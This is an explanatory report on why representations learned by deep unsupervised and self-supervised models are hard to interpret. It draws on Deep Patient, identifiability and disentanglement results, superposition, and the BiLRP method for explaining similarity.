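# Opacity of deep unsupervised learning and its consequences for reliability, maintainability, reuse and transparency

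## What unsupervised models are and what it means to call them opaque

Unsupervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program finds structure in unlabeled data. Deep unsupervised learning does this with neural networks, which pass numbers through several layers of simple arithmetic units. Training adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units. Engineers mostly use the trained model to build something else, such as a search engine, a diagnostic tool or a chatbot, so what it has learned matters to many people who had no part in training it. Often neither they nor the model's makers can say what it has learned, and such a model is usually called opaque.

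### Deep Patient

In *Deep Patient*, for example, Miotto, Li and colleagues (2016) trained a network on the electronic records of about 700,000 patients in the Mount Sinai health system in New York. For each patient, they kept age, gender and race, counted diagnoses, medications, procedures and lab tests, and summarized the free-text notes as a mixture of 300 topics. After they dropped the most common and rarest entries, each patient's record became a list of 41,072 numbers, about 99% of them zero.

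The network is an autoencoder, which means that it learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow middle. Training takes one patient's list x and sets a random fraction of its entries to zero, which gives a damaged copy x̃. An encoder turns the damaged copy into 500 numbers:

y = s(Wx̃ + b)

Here W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets, and s is a function that maps every result to between 0 and 1. A decoder then uses the same weights in the other direction, z = s(Wᵀy + b′), to produce a list as long as the original. The procedure compares z with the undamaged x by the cross-entropy, −Σ[x log z + (1 − x) log(1 − z)], which is smallest when the two agree, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The network can only do well by exploiting regularities in the data. For example, if the damage has removed an insulin prescription, the network has to infer it from the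 other entries.

Miotto and colleagues stacked three of these autoencoders, each learning from the 500 numbers that the one below produced. This training did not involve predicting diseases. For prediction, the team trained a separate random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, for each of 78 diseases. They trained the forests on 200,000 other patients, with the 500 numbers as input and recorded diagnoses as the correct answers.

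The test used 76,214 further patients and their new diagnoses from 2014. The main score was the chance that a model ranks a patient who gets the diagnosis above one who does not, so random guessing scores 0.5. Deep Patient averaged 0.773, a solid gain over the same kind of forest using the raw lists (0.659) or lists compressed by principal component analysis, an older and purely linear method (0.696). The review *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine* quotes an accuracy of over 90% for the model. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most patients do not get most diseases and a model that always predicted "no" would also be right most of the time. The F-score, which penalizes both false alarms and missed cases, more than doubled from 0.084 to 0.181 but was still low.

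The Deep Patient paper briefly acknowledges that the features neural networks learn are "not easily interpretable", and proposes pairing the system with a tool that would help clinicians see what drove a prediction. Joel Dudley, who led the team, was blunter in an interview with Knight (2017) for MIT Technology Review. Physicians find schizophrenia notoriously hard to predict, yet Deep Patient predicted it well, and Dudley did not know how. "We can build these models," he said, "but we don't know how they work." In Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*, he pointed out that many drugs are black boxes too, and said the opacity worried him less so long as clinical trials could show the models to be safe. He could not find out why the system had made a particular diagnosis, so he looked for clusters of patients who shared a diagnosis and worked out what they had in common.

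The schizophrenia result is probably less mysterious than the press coverage suggested. Random forests trained on the raw lists already scored 0.791 for schizophrenia, compared with 0.853 using the learned representation. Most of the signal was therefore already in the records, and only the improvement from the representation's 500 numbers is unexplained.

Both magazine articles wrongly describe the model as learning from test results. The researchers left the results out and counted only how often each test occurred. Miotto and colleagues partly blame this for the poor scores on hypertension and uncomplicated diabetes (below 0.6 with every method), since routine checkups screen for both and the number of tests is a poor way to tell sick patients from healthy ones. Test counts might help with schizophrenia, because an unusual run of tests and prescriptions could reflect a doctor's suspicion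 months before anyone enters the diagnosis. The model would then partly be predicting what doctors suspect. This is a guess, but if it is right, the reliance on doctors' habits is a weakness of the records and would exist in a perfectly readable model as well. Because this model is opaque, nobody can check the guess by looking at the 500 numbers.

### Training with and without labels

In supervised training, a person has supplied the right answer for every example, and the procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match those answers. Deep Patient's random forests were trained this way. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) describes unsupervised training as a search for patterns without feedback on which of them are useful or correct. An autoencoder's training target is its own input. Training in which the targets come from the data themselves is called self-supervised learning, and for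 convenience this report uses "unsupervised" broadly to include it.

Whether a model is unsupervised depends on where its training targets come from, not on whether people helped produce the data. Every diagnosis code in Deep Patient's input reflects a clinician's judgment, but no one specified that the autoencoder should give more weight to the code for schizophrenia than to the code for a sprained ankle.

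Such training produces an encoder, the network that turns an input into a representation. The representation, also called an embedding, is a list of numbers, in this case 500 per patient. A downstream model is any model or system built on those representations for a particular task, such as each of the 78 forests.

This arrangement reduces the need for labels, which take money and expert time to produce. *Opportunities and obstacles* describes work in which features learned without labels dramatically cut the number of labeled examples that a later supervised model needed. One encoder can also serve many purposes. Miotto and colleagues hoped to use theirs for prescriptions and for recruiting patients to clinical trials. *Deep representation learning of electronic health records to unlock patient stratification* (Landi, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2020) later used learned representations to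 sort patients into subgroups. People call a model a foundation model when it is large, is trained on broad and mostly unlabeled data, and has many uses.

Autoencoders are only one family of unsupervised models. Contrastive image models are trained on random crops of photographs. Training adjusts the encoder so that two crops from the same photograph have representations that are close together, while crops from different photographs have representations that are far apart. Image-text models, of which OpenAI's CLIP is the best known, apply the same idea to photographs and their captions, with one encoder for images and another for text. Anomaly detectors learn what ordinary data look like, for instance pictures of undamaged parts from a production line, and give a high score to anything that doesn't fit. Many of them are autoencoders that flag an input when its reconstruction error is large.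 Language-model pretraining teaches a network to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, using the word that actually follows as the correct answer.

Some of these models do not fit the term "unsupervised" well. Captions are written by people, so they are a kind of label, though a loose and noisy one not written for that purpose. Anomaly detectors usually need someone to decide which examples are normal. Chatbots are the case with the largest consequences. Developers pretrain a language model on text, but before release they also train it on example answers that people have written or approved, and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. An odd behavior in a released chatbot could come from any of these stages. To attribute it to pretraining, a researcher would have to find it in the model before the later stages, and many studies test only the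 released chatbot. Findings about chatbots are therefore weaker evidence about unsupervised learning than they may seem.

### Opaque to whom, and about what

The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process opaque to a person if that person does not know, at a given time, all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts that bear on whether to believe the output. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of being that person is. No human, for example, can go through every step of a large simulation.

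"Deep Patient is opaque" is an incomplete statement because it doesn't say to whom. The model is opaque to a patient who has never heard of it, to a physician who sees only a risk score, and to Dudley, but they are missing different facts, some of which could be learned by asking someone. Müller likewise treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, and grades it by whether experts also lack the relevant knowledge.

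Humphreys' definition has drawn two complaints. One is that it is too broad, an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) attributes to the philosopher Alvarado. Most people do not know how a book is bound, but we learn nothing about bookbinding by calling it opaque for that reason. The notion of essential opacity partly answers this objection.

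The other complaint is more serious. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) asks what counts as a relevant element. If the elements are large chunks of the computation, there are few of them and a scientist can know them. If they are single additions and multiplications, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart also imagines a scientist who has checked every calculation in a simulation. She could still fail to understand how the steps fit together, or what the result would have been if the input had been slightly different.

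Beisbart's argument is about simulations, but it also applies well to Deep Patient, whose three encoders contain about 21 million weights. Anyone on the team could have read those weights, but doing so would not have helped Dudley understand schizophrenia. Beisbart proposes to call a method opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition seems to describe the Mount Sinai team's problem better, and because it treats opacity as a matter of degree, it allows for tools that reduce opacity without eliminating it.

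It is still worth specifying, as Humphreys does, to whom a model is opaque, because people need to know different things about it. A physician about to change a prescription wants to know why the model produced a particular score, while an engineer moving the model to another hospital wants to know which of the original hospital's record-keeping habits it depends on. On this combined view, a system is opaque to a person who does not know, or cannot find out, the facts that matter for judging it.

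In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel sorts those facts by whether they concern the algorithm, how code realizes the algorithm, or a particular run of the code on particular hardware and data. She calls knowledge of these functional, structural and run transparency, respectively. She considers only the opacity that remains for skilled people, setting aside company secrets and users' lack of technical training. She cites the Deep Patient paper when discussing the "black boxes" that non-specialists often decline to use.

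Creel notes that a machine-learning system has at least two algorithms, the procedure that does the learning and the rule it produces. Deep Patient's learning procedure is public and fits on a page. Dudley's remark is about the learned rule, which converts a patient's 41,072 entries into 500 numbers and then into a risk score. Nobody could state this rule in terms that a physician would recognize.

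Code can be opaque even when the algorithm is clear. Before training, Mount Sinai's records went through software that mapped them to standard codes, a filter that removed negated findings from the notes ("no sign of psychosis"), and a program that extracted topics. If the filter had missed a common form of negation, training would still have run without an error message, and the average score might hardly have changed. Nothing suggests that this happened, but Creel describes a real case of undetected coding errors in cosmology. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran one model through two standard software packages, and the comparison exposed errors that their field had not known about.

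The arithmetic in a neural network's code is simple, and an engineer can trace one input through every unit, at least in a smaller network. Creel argues that the trace still leaves it unclear why the network produced its answer or how much each unit contributed.

Facts about a run concern what actually went into the machine and what the machine did with it. Creel's hardware example is a balloon-borne telescope, where cosmic rays flip bits in memory and corrupt the data, which reading the program would not reveal. For Deep Patient, the data are a likelier source of trouble than the hardware. Mount Sinai's records became fully electronic only in 2003, and older ones may have lost diagnoses or medications in the transfer, so a gap in a record can mean either that the patient was healthy that year or that information was lost. The Deep Patient paper also gives two sizes for the training set,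 704,587 patients in one place and 704,857 in another. This is presumably a typo and makes no difference to the results, but a reader trying to reconstruct the run could not tell from the text which number is right.

Creel argues that a person can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others, and the Mount Sinai case supports this. The team had the learning procedure, the software and the records, but did not know the rule the model had learned. They would have been in much the same position with a supervised network of 21 million weights, so this problem is common to deep learning in general. But someone chooses the names of a supervised network's outputs, whereas nobody specified what any of Deep Patient's 500 numbers should stand for.

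## Why training without labels produces representations that are hard to read

A training objective is the formula that scores a model's output. Deep Patient's objective scores only how well the rebuilt record matches the original, so any 500 numbers that allow an equally accurate rebuild score equally well, whatever they stand for. Language models and contrastive image models have different objectives, but those don't score what the models' internal numbers stand for either.

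### Two objectives

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, write such a model as two functions. The encoder f turns the text so far, x, into a list of d numbers, and g gives every token y in the vocabulary its own list of d numbers. The probability that y comes next is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x)

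The dot product f(x)·g(y) multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The exponential makes every score positive. Z(x) is the sum of these exponentials over the whole vocabulary, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training maximizes the average log p of the tokens that actually follow, so it rewards only a high probability for the right token.

Suppose that d is 2, that the vocabulary has three tokens with the lists (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and that f(x) = (2, 1). The dot products are 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now suppose we change the encoder so that its first number is the sum of the old two, which turns (2, 1) into (3, 1), and change the first token's list to (1, −1). The dot products stay the same for this text and every other, so the objective is unchanged even though the first coordinate means something new.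 *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that applying any invertible linear transformation to an embedding, and its inverse to the weights that follow, produces an identical model.

Training can also leave part of the encoder's output unconstrained. If the encoder produces a third number but every token's list has a zero in third place, the encoder's third number never affects a prediction, so it could encode anything.

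The contrastive loss works on pairs. In SimCLR, the method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, a program takes a batch of N photographs and makes two variants of each by random cropping, color distortion and blurring. An encoder turns each variant into a representation h, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns h into another list z. For variants i and j of the same photograph, the loss is

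ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

where k runs over all variants in the batch except i. Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles. The temperature τ is a constant that engineers choose, and a lower value makes differences in similarity count for more. With two photographs there are four variants. If variant i has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to the other two, and τ is 0.5, the fraction is 6.05/(6.05 + 1.22 + 1.22) = 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. Training lowers it by moving partners together and the rest apart.

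This formula depends only on the angles between the lists, so rotating all of them together does not change its value. Engineers then discard the projection head and use h, which the loss constrains even less because it depends on h only through the head's output.

The loss also doesn't determine how the encoder matches the pairs. Crops of one photograph tend to share a color distribution, and Chen and colleagues showed that color histograms alone are enough to tell images apart. When they used only one type of distortion, the model could match pairs almost perfectly and still have poor representations. Stronger color distortion made color less useful for matching pairs. As they raised it from an eighth of full strength to full strength, the accuracy of a simple classifier built on the representations rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while that of a network trained with labels fell from 77.0% to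 75.7%.

People shape what a contrastive model learns by deciding which differences between images it should ignore. In language models, the text partly determines which differences are ignored. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) shows that training pushes tokens with indistinguishable contexts toward the same representation and preserves the differences between tokens whose contexts differ. These objectives determine much more about which inputs end up close together than about what any one coordinate means.

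### Rotating a representation

Suppose that a program draws pictures of a ball, and that two independent factors, size and brightness, determine each picture. Both follow the standard bell curve (Gaussian) around an average of 0. The pair z = (z₁, z₂) then has the density

p(z) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

A model whose two coordinates were size and brightness would be easy to read. Rotating those coordinates by 45 degrees gives

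w₁ = 0.71z₁ − 0.71z₂

w₂ = 0.71z₁ + 0.71z₂

| Ball | Size and brightness (z) | Rotated coordinates (w) | Density, in z and in w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, average brightness | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) | 0.0215 |
| Large and bright | (2, 1) | (0.71, 2.12) | 0.0131 |
| Average size, bright | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 0.0965 |

The density depends only on the distance from the center, and rotation preserves distance. A second model could therefore use the rotated coordinates w, with a decoder that rotates them back and then draws what the original decoder draws. Both models give every picture the same probability, so no number of pictures could distinguish them. Brightening the large ball by one unit changes only z₂ in the original model, but in the rotated model it lowers w₁ by 0.71 and raises w₂ by 0.71. The first rotated coordinate means roughly "large and dark" and the second "large and bright".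 A rotation of 10 degrees would mix size and brightness in different proportions and fit the pictures equally well.

A linear downstream model loses no accuracy when the representation is rotated, since the rule "z₁ is above 1" becomes "0.71w₁ + 0.71w₂ is above 1". Decision trees can lose accuracy because they split on one coordinate at a time. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, trained tree-based classifiers on an unsupervised microscopy model's representations to recognize cells in which scientists had disrupted a particular gene. For the gene MTOR, the ranking score (0.5 is random guessing) was 0.690 on rescaled representations and 0.679 after a random rotation. The effect is small, but it means the choice of coordinates can affect accuracy as well as readability.

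Some layers cannot be rotated freely. Deep Patient's encoder applies the function s to each of the 500 numbers separately, which sets those coordinates apart from other possible axes. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. It makes features more likely to line up with single coordinates but does not guarantee it.

### The impossibility theorem and 12,000 models

The Gaussian is a convenient example because rotating it leaves it unchanged, but the problem is much more general. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that for any two or more independent factors z with a joint density, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, yet almost everywhere each coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. If the factors are not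 Gaussian, one can build such a function by transforming each factor into a Gaussian, rotating the result, and reversing the transformation.

Researchers call a representation disentangled if a change in one real factor changes only one of its numbers. By the theorem, a representation that is disentangled with respect to z is entangled with respect to f(z), and the observed data are the same whether z or f(z) produced them. Even unlimited data would not distinguish them, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out. However, the theorem is about arbitrary data sets. Real data have structure, and a method with the right inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others) might still find the true factors.

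Locatello and colleagues tested whether existing methods learn disentangled representations. They trained six methods, all variants of one type of autoencoder, on seven data sets of mostly simple images with known factors such as shape and position. For each method and data set, they tried six strengths of the term that encourages disentanglement and 50 random seeds (the arbitrary numbers that start off the random choices in training), for a total of 12,600 models. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the seed. Knowing the method, the data and the settings is therefore not enough to tell whether a particular run produced a readable model.

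The team also looked for a way to identify the runs with good disentanglement without using labels. Scores such as reconstruction error showed no clear relationship to disentanglement. The team then compared the settings that had scored best on one labeled data set with randomly chosen models. The selected settings did at least as well in 80.7% of trials on the same data set and metric, but in only 59.3% on a different data set and 54.9%, barely above chance, when both the data set and the metric changed.

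The experiment used small models and toy images, and other settings might have worked better, so it doesn't show that foundation models are equally erratic. But it does give reason to doubt that a sensible objective will produce a readable representation by itself. Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable sign that disentangled representations let downstream models learn from fewer labels, so a developer who cares only about performance has little reason to pursue readability.

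### What later proofs add and assume

Later researchers studied the more modest question of how far the data and the objective determine the representation, which they call identifiability. Nelson and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A model is statistically identifiable if retraining it gives the same representation up to a simple transformation, and structurally identifiable if the representation also matches the real factors behind the data. The impossibility theorem is about structural identifiability, while most of the encouraging results about large models are about statistical identifiability.

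Roeder and colleagues proved in 2021 that training a language model perfectly on unlimited data gives the same final-layer representation every time, up to an unknown linear transformation. The change from (2, 1) to (3, 1) above is an example of such a transformation. Their proof assumes that the models have equally long representations and satisfy a "diversity condition", under which the encoder's outputs and the differences between token lists each span the whole space. The condition rules out unused directions like the third number in the earlier example. Marconato and colleagues dropped both assumptions and showed that models with identical predictions still agree, up to a linear transformation, on the part of the space that affects predictions.

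They also proved that, under suitable conditions, certain linear patterns hold in all models with the same predictions or in none of them. In one well-known pattern of this kind, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Researchers who find a pattern that meets the conditions can therefore rule out that it is an accident of one model's coordinates.

Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) give a similar guarantee for contrastive models, up to rotation. It requires the random variants of an image to differ in a particular way, evenly across the true factors. Nelson and colleagues observe that nobody can check this without already knowing the factors.

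Real training also never reaches the exact optimum. Nielsen and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Nelson and colleagues, showed that two language models can have very similar next-token probabilities, by the usual measure, but quite different representations. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* notes that many representations have similar prediction loss and that the optimization procedure may itself favor some of them.

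Nelson and colleagues allow for a margin of error and extend the guarantees to a network's earlier layers. The representation in those layers is determined up to rotation, reflection and shifting, with an error that grows the more the later layers stretch or shrink distances. They remove the remaining rotation with independent component analysis (ICA), a standard technique that searches for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian. ICA would fail in the ball example, because every direction is equally Gaussian.

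To recover the real factors, those factors must also be independent and non-Gaussian, the process that turns them into data must roughly preserve distances, and the autoencoder must reconstruct its input perfectly. On synthetic images that roughly fit these assumptions, an ordinary autoencoder followed by ICA beat specialized methods most of the time. ICA raised the autoencoder's average score from 0.39 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how far each learned number encodes only one factor. However, the experiment used the true factors to select the best settings for every method, so choosing a good model without labels remains a problem.

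Nelson and colleagues also measured how closely retrained models agree. Between two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the average gap was 22% of the diameter of the space after the best reordering of coordinates, and 13% after the best linear transformation. They call the linear alignment of such models excellent, which seems generous, since it is not close enough to swap one copy's embeddings for the other's.

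*Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance* (2026) proves an identifiability result, using the proof checker Lean, for predictive training in the presence of irrelevant variation. The guarantee in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) holds only "up to gauge", meaning up to a choice of coordinates. This work makes it reasonable to expect that much of a model's geometry is not arbitrary, but finding out what the geometry represents still requires other methods.

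### Superposition

Even with the best coordinates, there might not be enough for each feature to have its own, because networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", although Elhage and colleagues admit that they have no fully satisfactory definition. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces the idea of superposition to earlier studies of word embeddings, from 2016 and 2018.

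In their simplest experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Superposition works when features are rare, as most words and topics are, because rare features are seldom active together. Neighboring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and a feature's reading is the dot product of the two stored numbers with that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the readings for features 1 to 5 are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Ignoring readings below 0.32 correctly leaves only feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1,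 the readings are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5, and the same rule leaves only feature 2, which is absent. Two or more features coincide in about 8% of inputs if each is independently active 10% of the time, but in 81% if each is active half the time.

No rotation would make this network readable by coordinates, since five features cannot have an axis each in two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues were careful to say that it was very unclear how far their toy results would carry over to real networks. The later evidence is fairly strong. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, point out that language models must represent more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions, and they found strong superposition in all four families of open models they examined. The crowding costs less than one might expect. For ν directions in m dimensions, the largest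 overlap between any two is at least

√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

The largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions must be at least 0.61 for five directions in two dimensions, but only 0.015 for 50,000 directions in 4,000. In the toy models of Liu and colleagues, more superposition went with lower loss at the same model size, so training for performance may well push networks away from arrangements that people can easily read. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to separate the overlapping features after training.

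### Checking a model without labels

With labels, an engineer can hold back some examples and count how often the model gets them wrong. An unsupervised model can also be scored on held-back data, but the score measures success at the training task, which can be a poor guide to the quality of the representation. SimCLR's color shortcut is one example, and *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* describes a more extreme one in models that predict their own next representation instead of the next word. If the encoder gives every text the same representation, the prediction error is zero, but the representation is useless for predicting words.

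Engineers therefore evaluate these representations with labels that were not used to train them. Chen and colleagues froze their best encoder, trained a linear classifier on it with labeled photographs, and reported 76.5% accuracy. Miotto and colleagues evaluated Deep Patient using 78 recorded diagnoses. All of the disentanglement metrics in the 12,000-model experiment require either many labels for the true factors or the program that generated the images. These tests only detect properties that the labels cover. An encoder that does well on photographs of animals and vehicles might also encode the type of camera, and the animal and vehicle labels would not reveal it.

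Even for supervised models, labels can show whether the answers are right but not why the model gives them. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton imagines a data set in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier could learn to call every orange object a basketball and still be accurate on held-out images from that set.

### How special is the unsupervised case?

Boge, a philosopher of science, distinguishes two dimensions of opacity in deep learning. How-opacity concerns how a network changes during training, and what-opacity concerns what it has learned from the data. He argues that researchers can reduce one without reducing the other. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, for example, addressed how-opacity by tracking how much information each layer carried about its input and the desired output, using artificial data whose meaning was irrelevant. Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek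 mainly addressed what-opacity. They trained a network to detect a hypothetical particle in simulated data, removed the information about the particle's mass, and measured the effect on the network's performance. For one version of the particle, the network could no longer tell signal from background. For another, it was reduced to guessing only after they also removed a quantity related to the angles of the outgoing particles.

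Boge thinks that unsupervised models create a special problem in exploratory science. The physicists could test for mass because they already had the concept of mass. But if an unsupervised model flagged an unexpected kind of event, and explaining it took a concept nobody has yet, scientists would have no list of candidate quantities to remove. They would also have no labels, which at least come from an existing idea about the phenomenon. Boge compares this to Faraday's concept of magnetic lines of force, which took two decades to develop fully.

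This worry is coherent, but what it describes has not clearly happened. Boge gives no case in which all of these conditions held, and his main demonstrations of what-opacity come from supervised networks that classify particle collisions or predict protein structure. What-opacity is therefore not unique to unsupervised learning. The plausible part of his claim is that what-opacity is harder to remedy without labels to start from.

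Søgaard's account gives even less reason to think that training without labels creates a special problem, because he does not list the absence of labels as a cause of opacity. He asks which properties of neural networks are enough to cause opacity, and tests each one by adding it to a model that people already find transparent, such as a small decision tree. The tree stays transparent with continuous values, nonlinear functions, or internal variables without a predefined meaning, which Boge considers central. Søgaard's example of such a variable is mass, which a tree could compute as volume times density and still be easy to follow. Size is enough to cause opacity, because nobody can follow a model with a million parameters from input to output. Training on small batches in a random order is enough to cause another kind of opacity, in which experts cannot say how the parameters came from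 the data.

Søgaard is probably right about why Dudley could not trace a prediction through Deep Patient's 21 million weights. But the rotated ball model has only two coordinates, and anyone can follow its arithmetic, so it is transparent by Søgaard's test. A person who had only the pictures and the model still could not tell from the fit that size and brightness were the real factors and "large and dark" was a mixture. Making a model smaller would make its computations easier to trace but would not solve this problem.

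Lipton argues that whether linear models are more interpretable than deep networks, as people often assume, depends on what one means by interpretable. If a person must be able to work through the model in reasonable time, a linear model with thousands of inputs may do worse than a compact network. If every part must have an intuitive meaning, the inputs must have one too. This rules out models with anonymous features, including a linear classifier on top of an unsupervised encoder, however few weights it has. A forest trained on Deep Patient's raw records would also be hard to work through, but its inputs would at least have names like "insulin" or "schizophrenia". Lipton does grant linear models one clear advantage, that their training provably arrives at a unique solution. Deep networks generally offer no such guarantee, with or without labels.

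Most of the mechanisms in this section also apply to supervised networks, which can pack features into too few dimensions and whose hidden layers have the same freedom of coordinates. The theorem of Roeder and colleagues covers both supervised classifiers and language models, because next-token prediction is mathematically a classification task with the next token as the label. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) derives a close relative of the contrastive loss from a supervised objective. When Nelson and colleagues compared two image classifiers trained with labels, the gap was 38% of the diameter after reordering and 18% after the best linear transformation, both larger than for the pair of language models.

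The main difference between these models is whether people can recognize what their outputs stand for. A supervised classifier's outputs have names, and a language model's are recognizable tokens. Deep Patient's output also has named entries, but its users discard it and keep the 500 numbers that make up the representation. SimCLR uses no names anywhere in training. To find out what such an encoder's representation contains, people have to propose a concept and then test for it, so they can easily miss anything they did not think to propose.

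## How researchers explain an unsupervised model, and how far the explanations hold

Most tools for explaining a neural network use attribution, which divides an output among the input features. If a classifier labels a photograph "cat", an attribution method gives each pixel a share of the "cat" score, and people can check whether the largest shares fall on the animal. An encoder outputs a list of unnamed numbers instead of a class score. A heat map for the 217th number would show which pixels contribute to it, but not what the number represents.

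One way around this is to use the representations to compute a number with a plain meaning, such as the similarity of two inputs, and explain that number. Another is to search the network's internal activity for units that correspond to concepts people can name.

### Explaining a similarity

A search engine built on an encoder often ranks items by the dot product of their representations. Rotating the whole representation space leaves every dot product unchanged, so it doesn't matter which axes training happened to settle on. (Stretching the space does change them.)

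Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, developed a method called BiLRP for explaining such similarities. Their derivation starts with a linear encoder, which multiplies an input x by a table of weights W. The similarity of x and a second input x′ is then

y(x, x′) = Wx · Wx′ = Σᵢᵢ′ (Wᵢ · Wᵢ′) xᵢ x′ᵢ′

where Wᵢ is the column of weights that belongs to feature i. The sum runs over pairs made of one feature from each input. The natural explanation of a similarity is therefore a table of pairs, not a heat map over one input.

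Deep networks are not linear, so BiLRP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method for classifiers. LRP starts from the output score and works backward, at each layer dividing a unit's share among the units that fed into it. BiLRP does the same with pairs of units, one from each input's pass through the network. If the pair (k, k′) holds the share Rₖₖ′, the pair (j, j′) in the layer below receives

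Rⱼⱼ′ = Σₖₖ′ [ zⱼₖ zⱼ′ₖ′ / Σⱼⱼ′ zⱼₖ zⱼ′ₖ′ ] Rₖₖ′

Here zⱼₖ, the contribution of unit j to unit k, is unit j's activity times the connecting weight, with positive weights increased slightly. A pair of units gets a large share if both are active and together activate a pair above them that also has a large share.

Suppose two photographs of dogs each have two features, "ear" and "grass". The ear has strength 1 in both photos, and the grass has strength 2 in photo 1 and 3 in photo 2. The encoder's first number is the ear strength, and its second is the ear strength plus twice the grass strength. The representations are therefore (1, 5) and (1, 7), and their similarity is 1×1 + 5×7 = 36. The 1 comes entirely from the two ears. The 35 comes from both features, because the second number is 1 from the ear plus 4 from the grass in photo 1, and 1 from the ear plus 6 from the grass in photo 2. Multiplying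 each contribution in photo 1 by each in photo 2 gives 1 (ear and ear), 6 (ear and grass), 4 (grass and ear) and 24 (grass and grass), which add up to 35.

| | Ear in photo 2 | Grass in photo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ear in photo 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Grass in photo 1 | 4 | 24 |

The model puts the two dog images close together, as a user would hope, but two thirds of the similarity comes from matching the grass in one image with the grass in the other.

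Keeping a share for every pair is impractical in a real network, since a layer of 10,000 units has 100 million pairs. Eberle and colleagues proved that ordinary LRP gives the same result if one runs it separately for each number in the representation and then combines the maps:

BiLRP(x, x′) = Σₘ LRP(φₘ, x) ⊗ LRP(φₘ, x′)

In this formula, φₘ is the m-th number of the representation, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one map by every entry of the other. In the dog example, the maps for the second number are (1, 4) and (1, 6), which give the same four products as before. This can still take a lot of computing. The layer they studied most produces 8,192 numbers for a 128-by-128-pixel picture, so they first used a random projection to reduce these to 100.

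Explanation methods are hard to test because nobody knows the correct explanation for a real network. Eberle and colleagues trained a network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences, where the correct explanation is the set of matching positions. BiLRP came closer to it than three simpler methods. BiLRP gives extra weight to positive connections, and without that weight it is the same as the best of the three, which produced spurious negative shares.

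Their work on face recognition is better evidence that the method is useful. They applied BiLRP to VGG-16, an image classifier trained with labels, and compared two of its layers. In the last layer before the classifier, the similarity of two faces depended on little more than the eyes or nose, while in a middle layer it depended on much more of the face. This led them to suspect that the last layer had lost too much information to tell people apart. They then trained simple classifiers to identify 605 people and, as they had predicted, accuracy was lower on the last layer (19%) than on the middle one (62%).

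BiLRP works on any network of a suitable form, regardless of how it was trained. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues used it on encoders trained without task labels and found, for instance, that a medical model matched X-rays by the text printed on them. Vasileiou and Eberle have since extended it to text encoders, according to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025).

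The shares add up exactly to the similarity only in networks without offsets, and few real networks lack them. There are also far too many pairs of pixels to display, so the software groups pixels into patches and hides the small shares. A person then has to look at the result and recognize a pattern. Eberle and colleagues consider it an advantage that they needed only one pair of historical astronomical tables to show that VGG-16 matched table borders and failed to tell digits apart. One pair of images can expose a fault, but it can't show how common the fault is. Finding no fault in a few pairs also doesn't show that the model has none.

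### Explaining an anomaly score

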